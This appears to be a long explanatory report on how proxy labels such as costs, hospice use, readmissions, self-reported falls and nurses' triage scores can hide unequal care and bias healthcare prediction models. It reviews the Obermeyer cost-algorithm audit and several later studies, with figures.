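| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores, at the actual enrolment rates | 18.3% | 3.4% |
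| Highest predicted number of conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted costs | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Highest predicted number of conditions overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The Black share of patients actually enrolled was 0.9 percentage points higher than if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that was not statistically significant. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, far less than a different label would have.

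The comparison reflects more than doctors' judgment, because enrolment also depended on which practice patients attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether their insurance had been continuous. The simulations could not include every such factor. Doctors may also have known things about their patients that were not in the records. Even so, the hospital never asked doctors about patients who scored below the 55th percentile, so they had no chance to correct those scores.

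### The manufacturer's test and the joint fix

After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

The researchers and the company then trained a new version with the same patients, inputs and method but a different label, an index that combined a prediction of health with a prediction of cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. (Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* gives 86%, but the counts in the original paper work out at 84%.)

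The replication matters because it extends the finding from one hospital to a national population, and because the company had little reason to want that result. The 84% figure is harder to interpret. The health part of the new label was based on active chronic conditions, which were also used to judge the result, so some improvement was likely. The test also used existing records, so it did not measure whether more Black patients later entered a programme or became healthier.

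### Was cost a reasonable target?

Optum called the researchers' conclusions misleading and objected to how the hospital had used the model, according to Healthcare Finance News. It said in a statement preserved by the AI Incident Database that the cost model was one of many pieces of information for choosing patients, and that the most important was the doctor's expertise. UnitedHealth pointed out that the researchers had confirmed that the model predicted cost accurately, "which is what it was designed to do", the Star Tribune reported.

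Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice in some respects. Care management is partly meant to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs plausibly offer the most scope for savings. Costs are also well measured and easy to obtain, and sicker people generally cost more. The choice was normal in the industry too. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar models.

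The researchers argue that total cost is a poor target even for saving money. According to research they cite, these programmes increase spending on primary care and help at home, and save money by preventing crises that lead to hospital stays. A programme with that aim should look for avoidable costs. The retraining experiment supports this, at least in this hospital's data. The model trained on avoidable costs found more of them than the model trained on total costs (21.5% against 18.7%), and its top group had about 50% more Black patients.

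Optum's appeal to doctors' expertise is also weak, because actual enrolment differed little from a random draw. Its complaint about the hospital is stronger, since a hospital that buys a cost prediction and treats it as a ranking of need is responsible for part of the mistake. But buyers may not know that they are getting a cost prediction. Obermeyer (2024) stated in written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, that many developers describe cost predictions as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs".

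None of the labels in the study measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme, which is what health systems want to know. Someone with six well-controlled conditions may gain less from a nurse's help than someone with two neglected ones. Counting chronic conditions measures illness more directly than costs do, but using that count to select patients still assumes that sicker patients benefit more. Testing this assumption would require comparing similar patients inside and outside the programme.

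### Limits of the audit

The detailed findings come from one hospital and one product. The manufacturer's replication covers many more patients, but the published account gives only one measure of the bias. The main analysis compares only Black and White patients. Obermeyer has since argued that poorer, rural and less educated patients face the same problem because they also receive less care than they need. The mechanism makes that likely, but the audit did not test it.

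The count of chronic conditions relies on recorded diagnoses, so underdiagnosis of Black patients could hide part of the gap here too. The count could also exaggerate the gap, because a hospital stay tends to add diagnoses to a patient's record and Black patients had more hospital stays. The test results don't depend on diagnosis codes and also show more severe disease in Black patients, which makes it difficult to dismiss the gap as an artifact of record-keeping. However, these results are available only for patients who were tested.

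Privacy rules prevented the researchers from publishing the patient data, so they released a synthetic copy with their code. Other researchers, including Mhasawade and colleagues, have reanalysed the synthetic data.

### Audits of other systems

Obermeyer told the Commonwealth Fund that, after the study appeared, his team worked with several private and government health insurers that used similar algorithms. He said every algorithm that predicted costs was biased. He gave no figures, and the insurers may not be typical because they had approached the team for help.

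A test of another commercial product, by contrast, found that high-scoring Black and White patients had nearly the same number of chronic conditions. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, Rode and Leida (2020) examined two cost-predicting models made by their employer, the actuarial firm Milliman. They scored Medicare patients on their 2016 claims and counted the chronic conditions in their 2017 claims, comparing 135,247 Black patients with an equal number of White patients of similar ages. In the top 3% of scores on one model, Black patients had an average of 21.5 conditions and White patients had 21.7. On the other model, both groups averaged 22.1. Across 10,000 redrawn samples, the gap in the first model's top 3% never exceeded 5%.

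Rode and Leida suggest that their models avoided bias because the models don't use past costs as an input and make little use of procedure codes. This agrees with the experiment in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, in which a model without past spending or demographics selected more Black patients. But Rode and Leida did not test a version with past costs added, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

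In Rode and Leida's age-matched sample, Black patients had almost the same number of recorded conditions as White patients (9.4 against 9.3) but higher average costs ($978 a month against $915). These data therefore don't show the shortfall in spending that caused the bias in the 2019 study. The shortfall may not exist among these Medicare patients, or it may be hidden because both the costs and the conditions came from insurance claims. Someone who rarely sees a doctor has both low costs and few recorded conditions. Rode and Leida had no test results to check this, and they acknowledge that their analysis misses undiagnosed illnesses.

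The result shows that training on costs does not always produce a measurable gap in recorded illness. The size of the bias depends on the patients, the inputs and how much spending differs between equally ill groups, so each system needs its own test.

The Hilltop Institute, a research centre in Maryland, produces monthly risk scores for Medicare patients in the state's primary care programme, using a model that predicts avoidable hospital events instead of costs. *Evaluating a Predictive Model of Avoidable Hospital Events for Race- and Sex-Based Bias* (Goetschius, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence of meaningful bias by race or sex. The institute was still updating the model's documentation in March 2026 (*Hilltop Prediction Models Specifications and Codebook*, 2026).

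Avoidable admissions are closer to what a care programme is meant to prevent, and in the 2019 experiments using a similar label selected more Black patients than using total costs. But counting avoidable admissions still leaves out people who struggle to reach a hospital. The organisation that built the system also audited it, as with the Milliman models.

### Whether cost-trained scores are still in use

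The 2019 paper cites an industry estimate that commercial risk-prediction tools of this type affect 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer later gave the Commonwealth Fund lower estimates of 70 million for the algorithm he studied and 150 million for the whole family of similar algorithms.

In February 2024, Obermeyer told the Senate Finance Committee that he believed cost-predicting algorithms were still in use for the same purpose. None of the companies had publicly disavowed them, and he did not know whether Optum was selling the original version, the improved one or something else. In the hearing record, the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), the committee's chairman, Ron Wyden, gave a figure of 100 million patients still affected, which Obermeyer did not confirm when asked. Obermeyer's testimony is informed, since he had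 worked with Optum and several insurers, but it rests largely on the fact that the companies had not announced any changes to their products.

At least one other vendor has kept cost as a target and added others. Arcadia, a health data company, describes a score that combines three predictions: total medical expenses, avoidable emergency visits and unplanned hospital admissions. The effect of combining them depends on how much weight each prediction gets.

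Cost-based scores remain in use for payment. Medicare pays private plans more for members with higher expected costs, and Milliman's *‘Unlinking’ from the past* (2026) describes the government's revisions to the formulas for 2027. Predicted cost is a better basis for these payments than for choosing patients for care, because the payments are meant to cover what a plan will spend. But past spending also reflects unequal access to care, as Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* points out. If a group has received too little care, a formula fitted to past spending can leave plans with too little money to provide that group with more.

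## Cohort studies of quality measures that hide unequal care

The 2019 audit exposed the bias in the cost label by comparing patients' costs with how ill they were, which was closer to what the hospital wanted to know. Other researchers have made similar comparisons for quality measures, most thoroughly for cancer care near the end of life. They used the Medicare records of patients who had died to check whether a standard measure showed the differences in the care those patients had received. They did not train predictive models on the measures, so any harm through AI is an inference from their results.

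### What a yes/no measure of hospice use leaves out

Hospice care aims to comfort people close to death instead of curing them. The National Quality Forum, a US body that endorses quality measures, has one for the share of cancer patients who die without entering hospice. It counts each patient as having entered hospice or not, regardless of how long they stayed.

*Black and White older adults' end-of-life experiences* (Ross, Ratangee and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that hospice stays of three days or less don't meet the needs of dying people or their families.

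Suppose two groups each contain 100 patients, and 60 in each group enter hospice. Those in group A enter 60 days before death and those in group B enter 3 days before.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ever in hospice | 60% | 60% |
| In hospice 30 days before death | 60% | 0% |
| In hospice on the last day of life | 60% | 60% |
| Average hospice days per patient | 36 | 1.8 |

Both groups score the same on the yes/no measure, but group A receives twenty times as much hospice care. The group that receives less care can even score higher. If 70 patients in group B entered hospice, still for 3 days each, group B would score higher than group A, even though group B would average only 2.1 days per patient.

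The National Quality Forum also endorses a measure of late hospice entry, defined as entry within three days of death. That measure would detect the problem in group B, but it is another yes/no cut-off. If group B's patients entered hospice four days before death, nobody in either group would count as late.

In real data the two measures can show disparities in opposite directions, so an analyst's choice of measure could change which group appears to receive worse care. Wasp, Alam and colleagues (2020), in *End‐of‐life quality metrics among medicare decedents at minority‐serving cancer centers*, calculated both measures for 126,434 Medicare patients with poor-prognosis cancers who died between April and December 2016. After adjustment for age, sex and other illnesses, 38.9% of minority patients had no hospice referral, compared with 33.2% of white patients. But late referral was less common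 among minority patients (10.8% against 13.3%).

### How a disparity signature keeps the timing

Khayal, O'Malley and Barnato (2023), in *Clinically informed machine learning elucidates the shape of hospice racial disparities*, replaced the single number with a disparity signature, the day-by-day difference between two groups in the use of a service. They built one for each hospital in three steps:

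1. For each patient, they wrote a row of 200 numbers, one for each of the last 200 days of life. The number is 1 if the patient was in hospice that day and 0 if not. Patients who enter hospice usually stay until death, so a typical row is a run of zeros followed by a run of ones.
2. They averaged the rows of the hospital's white patients, which gives the percentage in hospice on each day, and did the same for its patients of color.
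3. They subtracted the percentage for people of color from the percentage for white people. A positive value means that a larger share of white patients were in hospice that day.

If group A in the example is white, the signature is zero until 60 days before death, then jumps to 60 percentage points and falls back to zero for the last three days. The daily values add up to 34.2 days, the difference between the groups' averages of 36 and 1.8 days. The yes/no measure corresponds roughly to the last point of the signature, where the two groups are equal.

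To look for common patterns, the researchers smoothed each signature with a ten-day window and grouped similar ones by hierarchical clustering. They used Ward's method, which starts with many small clusters and repeatedly merges the two whose merger adds least to the variation within clusters. The researchers did not specify the patterns in advance, but they had to decide when to stop merging. They settled on seven clusters, partly by judging the results by eye.

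### What the signatures showed

The 2023 study used the same set of deaths as Wasp and colleagues. It kept only hospitals with at least 11 white patients and 11 patients of color, which left 45,125 patients at 362 hospitals.

| Main pattern | Clusters | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| More hospice use by people of color | 4 | 190 |
| More hospice use by white people | 2 | 106 |
| Little difference | 1 | 66 |

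So more than half of the hospitals showed the reverse of the disparity that many earlier studies had reported. These descriptions are simplified, though. In one of the four clusters with more use by people of color, white patients had higher use until about a month before death. People of color then had higher use, but the difference had almost disappeared by the day of death. In another cluster, people of color had slightly higher use two to four months before death, but white patients had higher use in the last month.

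A hospital's overall hospice measure did not predict its signature, and neither did its type, location or share of patients of color. Hospitals in the same city often fell into different clusters. Khayal and colleagues conclude that quality measures cannot predict disparities within a hospital. This is slightly too strong, because the clusters differed clearly in the gap between the two groups' hospice measures. Calculating the measure separately for each group therefore recovers some of the information lost in the overall figure.

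A second study, *Hidden figures underlying quality measures* (Khayal, Shin and colleagues, 2025), compared measures and signatures for 30,319 patients at 217 hospitals, again using deaths from 2016. It also covered palliative care, which relieves the symptoms and stress of serious illness. At the median hospital, the share of patients who received any palliative care was 5.35 percentage points higher among people of color, while the share who received any hospice care was 3.66 points higher among white people. The inequality in the signatures matched the inequality in the measures at only 46.5% of hospitals for palliative care and 39.2% for hospice.

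These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement chance would produce. A signature also describes more than a yes/no measure can, so some mismatch is inevitable. The small number of patients at each hospital is a more serious problem. The average hospital in the 2025 study had about 36 patients of color and 104 white patients. Even if every patient in both groups had a two-thirds chance of entering hospice, the gap between the groups would vary by chance from hospital to hospital, and the middle half of hospitals would span about 12 percentage points. The researchers observed a span of 12.45 points.

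Much of the variation between hospitals could therefore be noise. Both studies cover deaths from a single nine-month period, so they could not show whether a hospital had the same pattern a year later. They provide good evidence that a yes/no measure discards information about timing, but weaker evidence that any particular hospital treats its patients unequally.

The choice of measure also affects policy. Wasp and colleagues used yes/no measures to compare white and minority patients within leading cancer centres and found little difference. For example, 38.0% of white patients and 40.2% of minority patients had no hospice referral, a gap that was not statistically significant. Centres with more minority patients did worse on several measures, which suggests that policy should concentrate on those centres. Khayal and colleagues argue that every hospital needs to examine its own care. Their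 results support this, because opposite disparities in different hospitals can cancel out when researchers pool the data.

### Limits of the hospice studies

The data are now a decade old, but more recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. *Nationwide Analysis of Palliative Care Utilization Among Ischemic Stroke Hospitalizations* cites a study of Medicare patients with similar cancers in which disparities in palliative care stayed stable between 2018 and 2023, even though more patients received it. That study doesn't show whether the hospital signatures from 2016 still hold.

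The category "people of color" also combines Black, Hispanic, Asian, Pacific Islander and Native American patients, because Medicare's privacy rules prevent researchers from publishing figures for very small groups. *Existing Health Inequities in the Treatment of Advanced and Metastatic Cancers* describes how such pooling can hide differences in care. Kohli and colleagues studied 775,289 patients with metastatic cancer and found no significant difference in palliative care between white patients and Asian American and Pacific Islander patients as a whole. When they separated Asian American and Pacific Islander patients by origin, some, such as those of Indian or Pakistani descent with breast cancer, were less likely than white patients to receive palliative care. Patients of Japanese and Hawaiian descent with breast, lung or prostate cancer were more likely to receive it.

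*Advancing palliative care in cardiac arrest and cardiogenic shock* calls the billing codes for palliative care flawed and notes that smaller studies of electronic health records do not find the same disparities as national studies of claims. Disparities may also depend on location. *Sociodemographic disparities and hospice referral practice patterns* cites a study at one referral centre in which doctors referred a higher proportion of Black patients than white patients to hospice.

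The studies start with patients who died and look back, whereas doctors had to decide on hospice without knowing when a patient would die. The claims do not record what patients wanted, so a gap in hospice use may reflect a failure to offer it, the patients' own choice, or both.

### When less treatment counts as better care

Several other endorsed measures treat intensive treatment near death as a sign of poor quality. They count chemotherapy in the last 14 days of life, and more than one emergency visit or any admission to intensive care in the last 30 days. Minority patients fare worse on some of these measures. In the national data that Wasp and colleagues analysed, 38.3% of minority patients and 33.7% of white patients were admitted to intensive care in their last month.

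Calling this worse care assumes that the patients did not want the treatment. A team from the Center to Advance Palliative Care questions that assumption in an article for the Better Care Playbook. Its literature review found that Black patients are more likely than white patients to prefer life-sustaining treatment, and several studies suggest a greater wish to spend their last days in hospital. A patient advocate told the team that the hospital is the worst place in the world for some people and "a sanctuary" for others. Medicare's hospice rules add to the difficulty by requiring patients to give up curative treatment to enroll.

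The people the team interviewed thought these preferences might come from spiritual beliefs, a fear that doctors would withhold valuable treatment, or pressures on Black caregivers that make care at home difficult. But Wasp and colleagues cite evidence that minority patients may receive more aggressive treatment than they want.

An intensive care admission looks the same in claims data whether the patient insisted on it or nobody explained the alternatives. A measure that always counts the admission as a failure will mark down hospitals that followed their patients' wishes, but an analyst who attributes every disparity to patient preference will overlook poor communication. The palliative care team recommends asking patients directly whether they felt heard and understood, and whether they got the help they wanted for their pain.

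### Families' ratings of a death

Asking people about care has its own problems. Ross and colleagues used interviews conducted between 2018 and 2023 for a national US survey of older adults. After a participant died, a relative or another representative rated the quality of the person's last week of life from 0 to 10 and said how often the health system had taken the person's wishes into account. The sample included 450 Black and 2,048 white people.

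| | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the last week of life | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Wishes taken into account never or only sometimes | 27% | 16% |
| At least three days of hospice care | 25% | 42% |
| Died in hospital | 39% | 26% |
| Death was unexpected | 57% | 40% |

The families of Black patients gave higher ratings even though the patients were less likely to have had their wishes followed. Adjusting for wealth, education, age, place of death and other factors widened the ratings gap to 1.2 points and narrowed, but did not eliminate, the gap in whether wishes were followed.

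Ross and colleagues suggest that people judge a death against what they expect and against other deaths they have seen. Families who have long experienced poor care may be satisfied with less, while some white families may hope for an ideal death and feel disappointed. The groups may also have different ideas of a good death. The survey did not measure expectations, so these explanations remain untested. It also did not record the respondent's race. Black people made up 30% of those the researchers excluded, mostly for missing answers, but 18% of the final sample.

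By contrast, *Existing Health Inequities in the Treatment of Advanced and Metastatic Cancers* describes a survey of 1,447 relatives of cancer patients in which relatives of African-American patients were less likely to rate end-of-life care as excellent or very good. The studies asked different questions, and a family can think the care was poor and still feel that the last week went well. Black families do not always give higher ratings, and a single rating is an unreliable guide to the quality of care.

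Ross and colleagues warn against relying on one such score when insurers tie payment to satisfaction. The palliative care team notes that only a small, relatively healthy portion of patients complete the standard US patient-experience surveys, which largely leave out the sickest patients and those who are Black or Hispanic. Hospitals could improve these scores without improving care for the patients who don't respond.

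### Falls and safety incidents that staff do not report

Some quality measures depend on staff reporting their own failures. Care Compare, the US government's website for choosing a nursing home, publishes how often long-stay residents have serious falls or pressure ulcers, which are wounds from prolonged pressure on the skin. The homes report these rates themselves, and a high rate can lower their rating.

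Sanghavi and Chen (2023) checked these figures against Medicare hospital claims from 2011 to 2017 in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*. Sanghavi explains in UChicago Medicine's *Significant underreporting in safety data found on Nursing Home Compare website* that hospitals file claims to get paid and have no stake in a nursing home's rating. Across 13,179 homes, staff had reported only 60.0% of the serious falls and 67.7% of the severe pressure ulcers that sent a resident to hospital.

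| Event | Share reported by the home | White residents | Rate published on the website | Hospital stays per 100 residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious falls | Low (average 33%) | 73.3% | 2.6% | 1.2 |
| Serious falls | High (average 94%) | 86.9% | 3.7% | 1.3 |
| Pressure ulcers | Low (average 34%) | 74.9% | 6.3% | 0.8 |
| Pressure ulcers | High (average 95%) | 69.7% | 8.2% | 1.2 |

The nursing homes that reported the fewest falls looked considerably safer on the website, but almost as many of their residents went to hospital after a fall as at other homes. These homes had more Black residents, whereas the homes that reported pressure ulcers poorly had more white residents. The direction of the error therefore can't be predicted from a general rule that records are worse for minority patients.

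One possible explanation is that homes report an event more completely when they see it more often. Black residents went to hospital with pressure ulcers about twice as often as white residents, while white residents went to hospital after falls more than twice as often as Black residents. Homes where either event was more common also reported a larger share of those events. Sanghavi and Chen do not establish the cause.

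Nursing homes still underreport falls. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), found that homes had left out 43% of falls with major injury and a hospital stay. The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report falls. CMS agreed with the recommendation to make the data complete and accurate, but HHS OIG still lists it as unimplemented.

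Hospitals have a similar problem with incident reports, which staff file voluntarily when something goes wrong. *Inpatient patient safety events in vulnerable populations* (Schulson, Novack and Folcarelli, 2020) compared these reports with events that software detected in medical records at one academic hospital. Staff filed fewer reports about Asian and Latino patients, but the software found no difference in their risk. It found 11% more events among Black patients. A hospital that counted only voluntary reports could conclude that its Asian and Latino patients were safer than they were.

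*Race Differences in Reported Harmful Patient Safety Events* also found a higher proportion of white patients in a health system's voluntary reports, but it had no independent count of events, so the gap could reflect a real difference in harm. In one obstetrics and gynaecology department, staff filed fewer reports about Asian patients, but *Observed Versus Expected Distribution of Patient Self-Reported Race and Ethnicity* found no racial difference in which cases the department's committee reviewed, so a gap in initial reports does not always carry through to later stages.

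### Averages and adjustments that hide a gap

A rating that averages over all patients can hide unequal care even when the records are complete. Healthcare Dive reports that the Leapfrog Group, which grades US hospitals on safety, found that hospitals with higher grades generally had fewer adverse events. The pattern did not hold for patients of color or those on Medicare or Medicaid, who remained at higher risk of problems such as sepsis and blood clots after surgery. Leapfrog proposed separate grades for racial and ethnic groups.

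Risk adjustment can also create or remove a gap. In July 2025, Medicare stopped collecting race and ethnicity on several forms, including one for patients who start treatment for kidney failure. Medicare had used that information in its formula for rating dialysis centres by patient deaths. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) describes a simulation of the ratings with and without race and ethnicity, using data on 6,895 centres from 2017 to 2020.

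When race and ethnicity were removed from the formula, 27% of the centres with the highest proportions of Black patients moved into a better category, and about 15% of centres with fewer disadvantaged patients moved into a worse one. The gap in ratings between centres with more and fewer disadvantaged patients nearly disappeared, although patient outcomes were unchanged. The shift implies that the old formula predicted fewer deaths among Black patients than among otherwise similar patients, so their centres needed fewer deaths to earn the same rating. Neither set of ratings directly shows which centres gave better care, and Medicare has not yet said clearly how it will calculate future ratings.

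### What a model could learn from these measures

Hospitals already use AI in end-of-life care, though not necessarily models trained with hospice use as the label. *Equity in using artificial intelligence mortality predictions to target goals-of-care documentation* examines a hospital's score for patients' risk of dying within 90 days. Staff use the score to help decide which patients' wishes for care to discuss and document. Developers have trained models on other quality measures, such as readmission and completed preventive care. The studies of hospice, family ratings and falls show what could go wrong if developers also trained models on those measures.

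Suppose a developer trained a model on "any hospice use" to find patients who needed an earlier conversation about hospice. In the example with two groups, 60 days and 3 days of care would both give a label of 1. The model would predict 60% for each group and be perfectly calibrated, but its predictions would give staff no reason to approach group B sooner. A disparity signature could reveal this problem before training. Changing the label to days in hospice would capture the difference in timing, but it would still count a patient who declined hospice as a failure of the system.

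A model trained on family ratings could direct support away from Black patients, because it would predict better deaths for them, even though the health system followed their wishes less often.

The effect of unreported falls is easier to estimate. Sanghavi's earlier research found a 13-point gap in fall reporting between white and non-white residents, according to UChicago Medicine. If homes report 60% of falls by white residents and 47% of falls by non-white residents, a model trained on the reports will rate a non-white resident's risk about a fifth lower than that of a white resident with the same true risk. White residents do have more falls that lead to hospital stays, so the model would exaggerate a real difference. A prevention programme with few places would then give white residents more of those places than their risk justified.

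## Models trained on quality measures and clinicians' ratings

Developers already use some quality measures as labels, including readmission within 30 days and completion of recommended preventive care. Another convenient label is the score an emergency department nurse gives each patient on arrival, which records that one nurse's opinion of how urgent the case is.

### What a readmission label counts

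*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 350 published models predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Much of the interest in these models is financial. Readmissions cost Medicare about $26 billion a year, about $17 billion of it potentially avoidable, according to figures cited in *Impact of social determinants of health on improving the LACE index*.

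Wang, Weiner and colleagues built the label by checking whether another unplanned admission followed each adult hospital stay within 30 days. They left out stays in which the patient died or left against medical advice.

Hospitals can identify "unplanned" stays by interviewing patients, applying CMS's rules or using a separate algorithm, and some count every stay that begins in the emergency department. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* found no research on how the choice of method changes the recorded rates for different groups.

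Under a readmission measure, a patient who does not return to the hospital counts as a success, whatever the reason. Some of these patients have recovered, but others have become sicker and stayed at home because they lacked money, transport or trust in the hospital, and a few have died at home. In the statewide records that Wang, Weiner and colleagues used, patients who went to a hospital in another state also looked like successes.

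Poverty can also raise the recorded rate. People who can't pay for medicines or get a follow-up appointment are more likely to fall ill again, even after good hospital care. The two effects can cancel out, as in this invented example:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sent home | 100 | 100 |
| Become seriously ill again within 30 days | 20 | 30 |
| Get back into hospital | 18 | 18 |
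| Recorded readmission rate | 18% | 18% |

A model that fits this label will give both groups the same average risk, although 50% more patients need help in group B.

How much of this is label error depends on what the developers want the model to identify. If they are planning follow-up care and want to find patients who need support after discharge, all 30 illnesses in group B matter, and the error is that the label misses the 12 patients who never returned to the hospital. If they are judging hospitals and want to find poor care, the ten extra illnesses may also mislead them, because the hospital could have treated both groups equally well.

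### What the checklist found in four readmission models

The 2022 checklist study examined four readmission models: LACE, HOSPITAL, HATRIX and one from the commercial Johns Hopkins ACG system. All four are logistic regressions, which estimate risk by combining weighted inputs. The researchers imagined a hospital using the models to decide which patients get extra follow-up, and they judged each model from published evidence.

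The researchers had concerns about the prediction target in all four readmission models. LACE, HOSPITAL and the ACG model predict unplanned readmissions, while HATRIX predicts readmissions of any kind. Both targets measure hospital use, which depends partly on insurance, local services and willingness to seek care. The researchers warned that such models could systematically underestimate risk for people who face barriers to care.

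The inputs can raise or lower a score. Black patients and poorer patients use emergency departments more often for routine care, so a model that uses the number of past emergency visits may count routine care as a sign of illness. The models also use recorded diagnoses, medicines or test results, and patients with better access to care tend to have more of these.

Another problem with the ACG model was that its developers used insurance claims, while many hospitals run it on their own electronic records. Hospital records include the prescriptions doctors write, but claims include only those that patients fill. Black patients fill fewer of their prescriptions than White patients, so switching data sources could affect the two groups' scores differently.

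LACE and HOSPITAL, which use only four and seven inputs, raised the most concerns, and HATRIX raised the fewest. The ACG model had the most unanswered questions. These ratings show where bias could enter but don't measure its size. The researchers found no study that compared any of the four models' performance by race or income, although some of the models had been in use for more than a decade.

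### Errors by race and income

Wang, Weiner and colleagues, including several of the checklist's developers, later supplied some of the missing numbers. They applied LACE and a slightly reduced version of HOSPITAL to 10.6 million hospital stays in Maryland and Florida between 2016 and 2019, and compared predicted and recorded readmission rates.

| Patients | Recorded rate | Predicted by LACE | Predicted by HOSPITAL |
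|---|---|---|---|
| White, Maryland | 11.1% | 12.9% | 11.6% |
| Black, Maryland | 12.8% | 18.6% | 14.1% |
| White, Florida | 13.9% | 14.8% | 14.1% |
| Black, Florida | 17.1% | 21.3% | 18.3% |

Both models overestimated the recorded readmission rate for everyone, but by more for Black patients. The gap was largest for LACE in Maryland, which overestimated the rate by 5.8 percentage points for Black patients and 1.8 points for White patients. The overestimates were also larger for patients from low-income areas. The researchers also tested a model based on CMS's readmission measure. Overall, the models missed a larger share of readmissions among White and higher-income patients and raised more false alarms for Black and low-income patients.

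Comparing the model's predictions with the label can't confirm that this is the reverse of what the checklist warns about, although it looks that way. A false alarm here is a patient the model rated as high-risk who did not return. That patient may have been well, so that the hospital would have wasted a follow-up visit, or may have been ill at home, so that the model was right and the label was wrong. Wang, Weiner and colleagues caution that such error rates may reflect gaps in care and patterns of hospital use as well as faults in the model.

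The readmission label may understate Black patients' needs even though their recorded rates are higher. In the 2019 audit, Black patients also had higher average costs than White patients, yet costs still understated how ill Black patients were. Researchers cannot tell from hospital discharge records alone whether readmission has the same problem. They would also need information about patients who stayed at home, such as from follow-up calls to a random sample or linked death records.

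### Predicting who will miss preventive care

Health plans can lose money when too few members get the tests and treatments that quality measures count, so they phone or write to those who are overdue. Waymark (2025), a company that provides outreach and other support to Medicaid patients, announced a model for deciding whom to contact. It predicts which patients will miss the care counted by each of nine HEDIS quality measures. The study behind it used data on more than 14 million Medicaid patients in 25 states and Washington, DC.

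Waymark reports that the model is 85% accurate, which is hard to judge without knowing how many patients miss each measure. If 80% of patients missed a measure, a model that predicted a miss for everyone would be 80% accurate.

Adding data on social conditions to the clinical inputs improved the predictions, and on four measures it removed a difference in predictive performance between Black and White patients. Waymark's announcement does not rank the social factors or give the size of the original difference.

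Equal performance on the label matters because a model that is unreliable for one group will misdirect outreach to that group. But it doesn't show that a missed measure means the same thing in both groups. Someone tested at a free clinic may appear to have missed the test because Medicaid was never billed for it. As with bowel screening, a patient can also meet a measure without getting the follow-up that a positive result calls for.

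Waymark wants its outreach teams to use the model to focus on patients who are likely to miss a measure and leave alone those likely to complete it unaided. This reverses the usual danger of a biased label, because a group with a poor record of preventive care would get more attention. In the company's simulations, choosing patients this way raised the rate of closing care gaps by 35 percentage points compared with methods such as calling people in alphabetical order.

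A health plan could use the same predictions to decide which patients not to help. A plan seeking a bonus gains most from patients whom one phone call will persuade. A patient with a 98% chance of missing a measure may need transport, an interpreter and several visits, and the plan could reach a dozen easier patients for the same money. The plan could use the score either to prioritize high-risk patients or to pass over them, so only its rule for using the score determines who gets help.

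The label also omits how a patient would respond to outreach, which both policies depend on. Waymark describes the model as identifying those who "will benefit most", but the 85% refers to predicting missed measures. Two patients can be equally likely to miss a mammogram even if one has forgotten the appointment and the other has decided against it. To measure benefit, the company would have to contact some patients at random and compare them with similar patients it did not contact.

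Waymark also cites a 2024 study in which its services raised performance on seven quality measures by an average of 11.8 percentage points. The study supports outreach in general, but it came before the announcement of the new model, so it does not test the model's choices.

### The nurse's urgency score as the truth

Nurses in US emergency departments usually sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1, for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, to level 5, for patients with minor problems. The nurse assigns a level within minutes of arrival, before most test results are available, and the level affects how soon a doctor sees the patient.

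Researchers who build or test triage models often treat this score as the correct answer. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* used nurses' classifications as its gold standard and lists this as a limitation, citing a study that found a 14.7% error rate among nurses using the Korean triage scale. The researchers had 50 randomly chosen cases checked against physicians' classifications and found high agreement. This suggests that careless errors were rare, but nurses and physicians could also agree because they share a bias.

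The ESI does carry real information. In *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (2026), Waymark co-founder Sanjay Basu describes an early validation in seven emergency departments, where hospitals admitted 83% of patients at the most urgent level and 4% at the least urgent. He also describes a much larger 2023 audit, in which a Kaiser Permanente research network compared the scores from 5.3 million visits with the care each visit turned out to need.

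The audit classified 32.2% of the scores as wrong. Most of the wrong scores overstated the patient's urgency, but 3.3% of all scores (176,131 visits) understated it, which is more dangerous. Nurses understated urgency about 19% more often for Black patients than for White patients. A model trained on these scores would learn to do the same.

The true gap could be larger than 19% because the audit's standard may hide part of it. If staff order fewer tests for one group, that group's visits will seem to have needed less care, and urgency scores that are too low will look correct.

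### Triage scores in a model of children's admissions

A triage score can also be an input to a model. In *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients*, Coggan, Bischops and colleagues (2025) studied 339,400 visits to the emergency department of a children's hospital in Boston between 2019 and 2024. They matched Black and Hispanic patients with similar non-Hispanic White patients, then compared the groups on the nurse's triage score and the later decision whether to admit the child.

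Black children's odds of receiving triage level 2, the second most urgent, were 30% lower than those of matched White children. Among children who received level 2, Black children's odds of admission were 14% lower. This second gap suggests another disparity at the admission stage, or differences in illness that the records don't capture. If nurses had only set a higher bar for Black children, those at level 2 should have been sicker than White children at the same level, and doctors should have admitted them more often.

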